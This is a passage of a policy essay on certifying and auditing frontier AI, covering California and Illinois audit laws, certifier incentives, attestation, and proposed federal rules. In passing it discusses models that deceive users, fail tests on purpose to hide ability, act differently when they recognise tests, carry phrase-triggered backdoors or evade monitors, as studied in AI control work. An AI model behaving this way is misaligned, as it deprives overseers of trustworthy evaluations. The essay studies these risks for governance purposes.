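Certification offered developers a large legal benefit. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage could win by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the plaintiff proved intentional misconduct. This defense also protected businesses that used a certified model.

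The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, explains the problem with an example. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. When one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can't hold either the company or the developer liable. The committee added that businesses would have a reason not to examine a certified model too closely, because knowing less would make it easier to deny having caused harm on purpose.

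The committee also doubted that the certifiers would be independent. The certifiers would have audited their own boards and funding and sent the results to the attorney general. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers. The people who know a field best often propose its rules, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But competition among a handful of certifiers, one of which had sponsored the bill, would have been a weak check on any of them.

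A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI was changing too fast for ordinary agencies. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that courts can already give credit for good standards, since a developer that meets them can argue that it took reasonable care. They added that victims shouldn't lose their claims because of poor standards.

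Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with contrary evidence. This gave developers much less protection, because the injured person in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The bill still stalled in another committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

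### What California enacted

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version. When McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, he dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a more ambitious draft from that summer. The commission would have written safety standards, and a designated organization would have had to be able to verify that a system had reached an appropriate level of risk and would stay there. That requirement comes close to certifying behavior, but legislators removed both it and the commission in August.

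GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 as Chapter 179. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating organizations to assess AI developers and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications, metrics and methods. The organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. The law doesn't provide for certifying models, so it has no rules about how long a certificate lasts. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that a developer had an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

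A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". To register, an auditor provides contact details, any accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy, but doesn't have to pass an examination.

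The rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors can't have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't evaluate their own work. They must keep their evidence for ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

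Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. The auditor therefore mainly examines the developer's conduct rather than the model's behavior, though the two can overlap. For example, California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and an auditor could hardly judge that protocol without trying the chatbot. But a report that the required controls exist and work is still a process audit, the weakest kind of certificate, and it doesn't have to include a failure rate.

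### The audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory for large frontier developers, but their scope is much the same. Under the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosures, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a developer that follows a lax framework could get a clean report.

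| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Not under these two laws | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is a large frontier developer |
| What does the auditor examine? | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules, and internal controls |
| Who may do it? | Registered auditors from 2029 | Anyone with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
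| Who gets the report? | The client | The public and state officials, after the developer's redactions |

Illinois starts its audits a year before California has to open its registry, and it has no registry of its own. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but haven't worked expertise on frontier models into their methods. Specialist laboratories know the models, but they test them and don't usually audit compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. The two run a company that sells AI assurance, so they benefit if people accept this diagnosis. Still, Latham & Watkins also expects few qualified candidates at first. So did the Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups that opposed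 AB 1405, which called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". (The Malackowskis overstate one point, because the act bars financial interests and not every research tie is one.)

Developers also have a reason to prefer an undemanding auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits.

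### Regulators that compete for customers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already proposed the idea behind the original SB 813 in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might set a maximum accident rate, for example, and let the regulators choose the tests and monitoring. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's target, and the government would check their results.

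Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that met a licensed certifier's standards would get a safe harbor, meaning people couldn't sue it for harm caused by customers who misuse its models. The certifier would audit the developer every year. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or a model that escapes its developer's control. If the government revoked a certifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose the protection.

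Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't owe compensation when a caller commits fraud. He also worries that a single powerful AI regulator would attract lobbying from every industry that wanted protection from automation. Several smaller certifiers would be harder to capture all at once, and they could specialize in fields such as robotics or biology.

Both proposals need the government to judge results, and Hadfield and Clark's depends on it almost entirely. This is feasible for car accidents, which officials can count, but much harder for rare disasters, because a careless certifier and a careful one may both have perfect records for years.

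### Will developers choose the easiest certifier?

A certifier that depends on its customers for income may lower its standards to attract them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted such a race to the bottom, which has happened in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The breast implant maker PIP also chose and paid its certifier.

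Certification can be too lenient even when every certifier is honest. If five certifiers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all five has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one pass. A public record of every application, including withdrawn ones, would let later certifiers see what earlier ones found.

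In an experiment reported in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested some stronger remedies at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that needed regular pollution audits. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not, and their plants reduced their pollution.

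That is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. But the researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than one of a model's resistance to attack, where two skilled teams may honestly reach different results.

Some of these remedies have been proposed in the United States. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verification organizations, receive their results and suspend any that do poor work. But developers would still choose their auditor from the licensed organizations. The California and Illinois laws also let developers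 choose. They ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

Certifiers could also have money at stake. If a lenient certificate brings in $2 million in fees and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will discover the leniency, the penalty has to exceed

$2 million / 0.05 = $40 million

to make leniency unprofitable. A certifier might deposit that sum as a bond, which would also help to compensate victims. But a small nonprofit couldn't afford this, so the requirement could leave the market to a few large firms.

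If there were only three certifiers, officials would hesitate to revoke one's license, because closing it could suddenly leave a third of the industry without legal protection. This makes revocation a less credible threat. Smaller penalties that officials would actually use, such as fines or a ban on new customers, might do more to keep certifiers strict.

### What a certificate should be worth in court

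| Effect of a certificate | Proposal | When an injured person can still win against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Near-complete defense | SB 813, March 2025 | If the harm was intentional |
| Safe harbor for misuse | Ball | If the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or lost control of the model |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care | SB 813, May 2025 | If there is good evidence of carelessness |
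| Relevant evidence | SB 813 as enacted | As before, though the court may consider the audit |

The first two options can leave victims to bear the losses from a certifier's mistake. Ball's version is more defensible because it covers only misuse, where somebody else is more directly to blame. But misuse by determined attackers is the risk certifiers can measure least reliably. A developer can also do more than a telephone company to prevent misuse, by filtering requests, monitoring accounts and training the model to refuse. A safe harbor would weaken the developer's financial incentive to do more of this than the certifier requires.

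Treating an audit as relevant evidence seems right for the certificates available now. A court can ask whether the audit covered the version that caused the harm, how thoroughly the auditor looked, and whether the developer learned of a problem afterward, so an audit helps a careful developer without letting a careless one escape liability.

The drawback is that developers gain little by volunteering. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. Insurers might also charge less to cover an audited model, and they would want a strict auditor because they pay when the model fails. Underwriters Laboratories, the product testing company that an insurance investigator founded in 1894, grew out of a similar interest in preventing electrical fires. California's voluntary system will show whether developers volunteer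 without being offered immunity.

### What a certifier needs

An outside certifier of the chat service for Lantern, the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, would need more access than a customer has. It would have to test the service as sold, the filter by itself, and the model with the filter off, to learn how much damage each failure could do. It would also need the logs of blocked requests and records from the account check.

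Neither state guarantees all of this. Illinois gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted documents, but lets the developer make them read the documents on its premises and limit their note-taking. The auditors' job is to check compliance, so a developer could argue that they don't need to test the model. Anthropic's proposal would go further by giving evaluators access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk report, along with reasonable answers to their questions. They would publish any disagreement with the company's main claims. They couldn't disclose confidential information, but the company generally couldn't stop them from publishing their concerns.

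Thorough investigation is expensive. METR, an independent testing organization, used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens to investigate the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems, not counting the investigators' time. If certifying one version of a model cost as much and a developer released six versions a year, the total would be $2.4 million, or about 0.5 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois audits become compulsory. The largest developers could easily pay that, but a startup might not be able to. A nonprofit certifier would also need a source of tokens, and if it accepted free ones from the developer, it would depend on the company it was judging.

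### When a certificate should lapse

Yearly audits suit a company's procedures but not its models, which frontier developers replace every few months. The March 2025 version of SB 813 addressed this by requiring each certifier to specify how long its certificates would last and which updates would require a new one. But a certifier could have attracted customers by letting them make bigger changes without a new certificate, so the government should probably set the minimum rules.

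Small updates can add up, so a certifier should compare every new version with the one it originally certified, not with the previous one. A workable set of rules might look like this:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The filter | A new classifier blocks a reported jailbreak | Repeat the attack tests and count harmless requests that the filter now blocks |
| The model | The developer retrains it on new code | Repeat all the tests |
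| What the system can reach | The chatbot can now send email | Write a new specification and certify again |
| The outside world | Someone publishes a working attack | Test it at once, and suspend the certificate if the failures exceed the limit |

The last case is easy to overlook because the product hasn't changed. A certificate that ends only on its expiry date would stay valid for months after a way to defeat the safeguards became widely known.

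### Is the public using the certified model?

Customers of a hosted service can't compare the model's cryptographic hash with the one on the certificate, but they can check whether its answers differ from those of the certified model. In 2024 the Stanford researchers Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights. Eleven gave statistically different outputs. Companies often compress models to save money, so a difference doesn't prove deception, but compression can change how a model behaves.

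A certifier could run the same comparison for a closed model if it kept a sample of answers from the certified version. The test might miss a rare change, such as a backdoor that responds to one phrase. A dishonest developer could also recognize the certifier's account and route that account's requests to the certified version, so the certifier should use ordinary-looking accounts.

Special hardware can provide more direct evidence. In remote attestation, a chip computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the hash with the certified one, without seeing the weights. Apple uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, where iPhones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. For a chatbot, the hash would also have to cover the filter,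 the hidden instructions and any backup model. Claude Fable 5, for example, passed some requests to an older model, so a certificate for the service would have had to list both models.

Attestation depends on keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. Because the attack requires physical access to the server, customers are protected against outsiders but not against whoever runs the data center, which may be the developer.

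A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that a particular answer came from those weights. A 2024 system called zkLLM could do this for models with 13 billion parameters, but each proof took up to about 15 minutes. Proving every answer would therefore take too long, but a certifier could demand proofs for a random sample after the developer had committed to its answers. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of its answers, a certifier who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

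## How could a law combine the two?

Lawmakers can use capability to decide which developers must prove that a model is safe, then use evidence about the model's safeguards and behavior to decide whether the developer may release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and several members of Congress proposed versions of this in 2026. Others think the law should target the uses of AI or the companies that build it, or prohibit superintelligence for now.

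### Regulating uses

AI usually does harm in a particular setting, such as a bank or a hospital, where laws and experienced regulators already exist. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) therefore prefers to apply existing law to AI within each industry. Nobody would then have to certify a general-purpose model for every task it might perform.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best argument for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may just tell someone about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The attachment makes the email malicious, but the model writes the email without access to the attachment. To reliably refuse phishing requests, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

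A certifier can't truthfully guarantee that a useful model will never help with phishing, and a regulator who restricted that capability would also be restricting the ability to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners. They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever people do with it. They also want testers to keep measuring what attackers can do with the best models, but to give defenders early warning rather than to set a test that models must pass.

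Their argument works well for email but less well for a working attack program, which far more people could use to cause harm. In 2024 they thought open models that find software flaws added little risk, but models have since become much better at finding them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. That seems right, because an email scanner can catch a bad link but can't fix a model that deceives its own users.

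Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make a similar objection to regulating only uses. A tendency to deceive would arise in training, and customers would rarely be able to detect it. Rules about use can also reach further than intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs. They argue the bill might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

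### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies. Their example rules apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare these developers to banks. A pill that is safe when it leaves the factory usually stays safe, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a sound financial product risky. The risk from an AI model can likewise depend on how its developer changes it, guards its weights and uses it internally.

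Rules that apply to a whole company can cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the monitoring. They also avoid arguments over whether an update counts as a new model, because the company can report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if legal duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A trigger based on spending applies regardless of test results.

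The main objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion, or to people who modify a downloaded model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. Their trigger therefore suits a law for monitoring frontier AI development, but not one for keeping a particular capability away from everyone. The trigger also does not specify what the companies must do, which could range from publishing reports to accepting constant inspections like those at nuclear plants.

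### Prohibiting development until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably. A behavioral guarantee could help to lift this capability restriction, but no single company or certifier could lift it alone.

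The argument for a ban is that people may get only one chance to control a superintelligent system. It might escape control during training or internal use, before anyone tested it for release. If so, it makes sense to require proof before development rather than before sale.

Opponents doubt that governments could define or enforce the ban. A related proposal would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether that pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants speed limits on self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment,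 Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones. This delay is very short compared with a ban, but it applies to a company's internal use of a model, which a certificate for a public product would miss.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Outside testers would examine each model above a compute threshold for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei added that the most powerful systems may eventually be more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and may then need stricter rules.

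A more detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It includes a company-based trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. Anthropic expects that the framework may eventually need a capability threshold too, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

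Once a developer is covered, the regulator's test becomes whether its models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working. A dangerous capability therefore isn't enough by itself to stop a release. Possible penalties include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

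Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of these powers. One is to let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant risk by the developer or an outside evaluator, and not on its own opinion of the risk. That might have prevented the order against Fable 5, but it would make the agency rely heavily on the evaluator. If an evaluator wrongly found a model safe, officials would have to show that the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or short of time or access.

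OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, is weaker on this point. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. In a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator without the power to refuse a release doesn't really control it. The rule would also be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

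OpenAI's approach has the advantage that no single official could keep a product from the public for political reasons. Developers would still have to publish CAISI's findings and could be liable for severe harm. That may be enough for most risks, but not for harms such as a pandemic, which a later lawsuit can't undo.

In September, OpenAI's Lehane called for "capability-based" federal rules, a term that mostly describes who would have to comply. The rules would apply only to the handful of companies with the most capable systems and would include independent assessment. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would evaluate safeguards and the remaining risk as well as capabilities. Both companies would therefore use capability to trigger scrutiny and then consider how the deployed system behaves.

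Congress has moved closer to Anthropic's position on blocking models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under discussion in early December, all of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would. Under the July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), since revised, a developer "deploys" a model by letting others modify or copy it, which seems to include publishing its weights.

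The best argument for combining the two approaches is that it spares most developers and lets a company sell a dangerous model if it can control the danger. The main objection is that much of the necessary science doesn't exist. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward self-improvement. If Congress replaced state laws before CAISI had working tests, there could be a period with no effective rules. Khan thinks government staff might be able to assess frontier developers sooner and more independently than a new private industry could, since there are only about five of them.

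### Who would benefit from these rules?

Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer the rules they propose. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. His November essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

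OpenAI would benefit from one federal law instead of many state ones, and from an evaluator that can't stop its releases. Khan adds that its focus on catastrophes leaves out fraud, privacy and discrimination, the subjects of many rules that cost AI companies money. Mandatory tests could also add costs for any startup that grows large enough to need them.

These interests are a reason to read the details closely, but they don't make the proposals wrong. Some details go against the companies' interests. Anthropic's framework, for example, gives no safe harbor to developers that comply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care.

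Companies may have more influence over the tests than over the law. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on ways to measure self-improvement, and whoever defines the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI would struggle without the companies' expertise. To limit their influence, Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and giving the public agency the final say.

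### How a developer could prove its case

Under a combined law, a developer could present its evidence as a safety case. In a 2024 paper on safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen described several kinds of argument. Three of them correspond closely to the choice between capability and behavior:

| Argument | Evidence needed | What could defeat it | Could it cover open weights? |
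|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | Low scores after testers remove its refusals, retrain it and give it good tools | Better elicitation, or a model that hides its ability | Yes, if the tests match what attackers can afford |
| Its safeguards are sufficient | Attacks on the whole service, secure weights, reliable monitoring and fast repairs | A new jailbreak or stolen weights | No, because users can remove them |
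| People can trust the model | Good behavior in tests that it can't tell from real use, plus evidence about its training and internal workings | Test awareness or a hidden backdoor | Not against users who retrain it |

If a developer proves that its model can't do a dangerous task, the model falls outside the restricted group and needs no behavioral certificate for that danger. The proof has to include a serious search for hidden ability. For example, testers can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose.

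The argument from safeguards assumes that the model is dangerous and concerns the service around it. If the worry is that the model will misbehave, testers can partly avoid the problem of test awareness. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a team of people should play the part of a malicious model and try to get harmful actions past the monitors. If the monitors catch the team's best attempts, the result doesn't depend on how the real model behaves when tested, though it does depend on the team being at least as good at evading the monitors as the model would be.

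The claim that an AI system can be trusted is the hardest to support with today's methods. Anthropic's tests, for example, didn't reveal how severely Mythos 5 could misbehave. A regulator might reasonably accept good behavior in tests as evidence for an agent that books flights, but should demand one of the other arguments when a failure could kill thousands of people.

A safety case can also look stronger than it is when each step seems reasonable. Suppose a case for Lantern's chat service depends on the claims that the filter works, the account checks work, and the weights stay secret. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, the assessor should be about 86 percent confident (0.95³) that all three are true.

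### Different access for different users

Access tiers let vetted users do things the public can't. Lantern's developer might let everyone ask for repairs to code they paste in, but provide working attacks only to customers who prove they control the target. A few approved laboratories could use the model on monitored computers without its filter.

Each tier would need its own certificate, because the users, safeguards and likely requests differ. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish new documentation if it gave general access to a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. That would stop a developer from certifying a strict version and then quietly offering everyone a looser one.

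But vetting has drawbacks. A volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may find it harder to qualify than a bank's security team, and identity checks collect private information. Some attackers will also get through, so the developer still has to monitor approved users. If a developer approves 5,000 accounts and one in 500 belongs to an attacker or has been stolen, ten accounts give attackers access to the less protected model. Tiers don't work for published weights, since the developer can't stop users from sharing copies.

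### Agents that have to obey the law

Some legal scholars would require AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, to obey the law themselves. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. A human employee may refuse to falsify records because of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent might not refuse unless its developer designed it to.

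Amodei makes a similar proposal for autonomous weapons, which he thinks should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. The weapons could have an off switch controlled by judges or a legal panel, training to recognize legitimate authority, or both.

Requiring AI agents to obey the law would give certifiers a specification that legislatures have already written and courts already interpret. A certifier could test whether an agent refuses to destroy evidence or pay a bribe. But whether an action is legal often depends on facts the agent doesn't know or gets wrong. For example, whether entering a computer system is a crime can depend on whether the owner gave permission. A duty to obey the law wouldn't have stopped Mythos 5 unless the model had recognized that its targets were real.

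Many dangerous answers are lawful, such as an ordinary email that someone later uses for phishing. Laws also differ between countries, so a certificate would have to specify which countries' laws the agent follows. A duty to obey the law seems useful as one part of an agent's specification, alongside firm limits on what it can access, but it doesn't replace controls on dangerous capabilities.

### A comparison with invented numbers

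Suppose a regulator has to choose between certifying Lantern for public use and restricting it to vetted customers. A simple estimate of the yearly harm from public use is

expected harm = A × f × x × D

where A is the number of harmful attempts a year, f is the share that get past the safeguards, x is the share of those successes that lead to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and D is the damage from each attack. The regulator compares this with the benefit that the public would lose under a restriction. All the numbers below are invented, and for simplicity they assume that the restriction prevents all the harm.

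| | Hosted Lantern | Hosted biology model | Lantern's weights, no open rival | Lantern's weights, equal open rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts a year (A) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed (f) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share that add an attack (x) | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Damage per attack (D) | $5 million | $100 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Expected harm a year** | **$5 million** | **$1 billion** | **$5 billion** | **$250 million** |
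| **Benefit lost a year** | **$200 million** | **$200 million** | **$300 million** | **$300 million** |
| Better choice | Certify | Restrict | Restrict | Release |

For hosted Lantern, certification is clearly better than a capability-based restriction. The harm would equal the benefit only if the failure rate reached 4 percent, 40 times the certified rate. The exact certified rate therefore matters less than whether something, such as a jailbreak that anyone can copy, could make the actual rate far higher.

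If someone published a jailbreak that worked half the time, the expected harm would rise to $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 million a day, even with no new attackers. If the developer fixed the problem within a week, the extra harm would be about $48 million, and certification would still be the better choice. After about a month without a fix, the extra harm would exceed a year's benefit from certification. A certifier should therefore test how quickly the developer can detect and repair a failure, as well as how often the filter fails.

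The biology model has the same certified failure rate and a tenth as many harmful attempts, but the restriction is still the better choice because one attack would do so much damage. Certification would be better only if the failure rate were below one in 5,000. To show this, by the rule of three, a certifier would need to run 15,000 test attacks without a failure. The result here depends on the damage figure, which is one of the hardest to estimate.

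With open weights, the certified failure rate no longer affects the result, because attackers can remove the safeguards. The result depends mostly on x, which measures how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. If no comparable model is available, releasing the weights does far more harm than good. If an equal model is already public, x might fall to 0.5 percent, and release becomes slightly better. The two choices are equal when x is 0.6 percent, so a small error in comparing Lantern with its rivals could change the answer. To estimate x, the regulator has to test the capabilities of both models with their safeguards removed.

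A rival might also publish an equally capable model six months later. Restricting Lantern's weights until then would prevent about $2.5 billion in harm and cost the public about $150 million in benefits. Both figures are half the yearly ones, so the shorter period doesn't change which choice is better. But the restriction could be worth more than the table shows if software companies used those six months to fix the flaws that Lantern can find.
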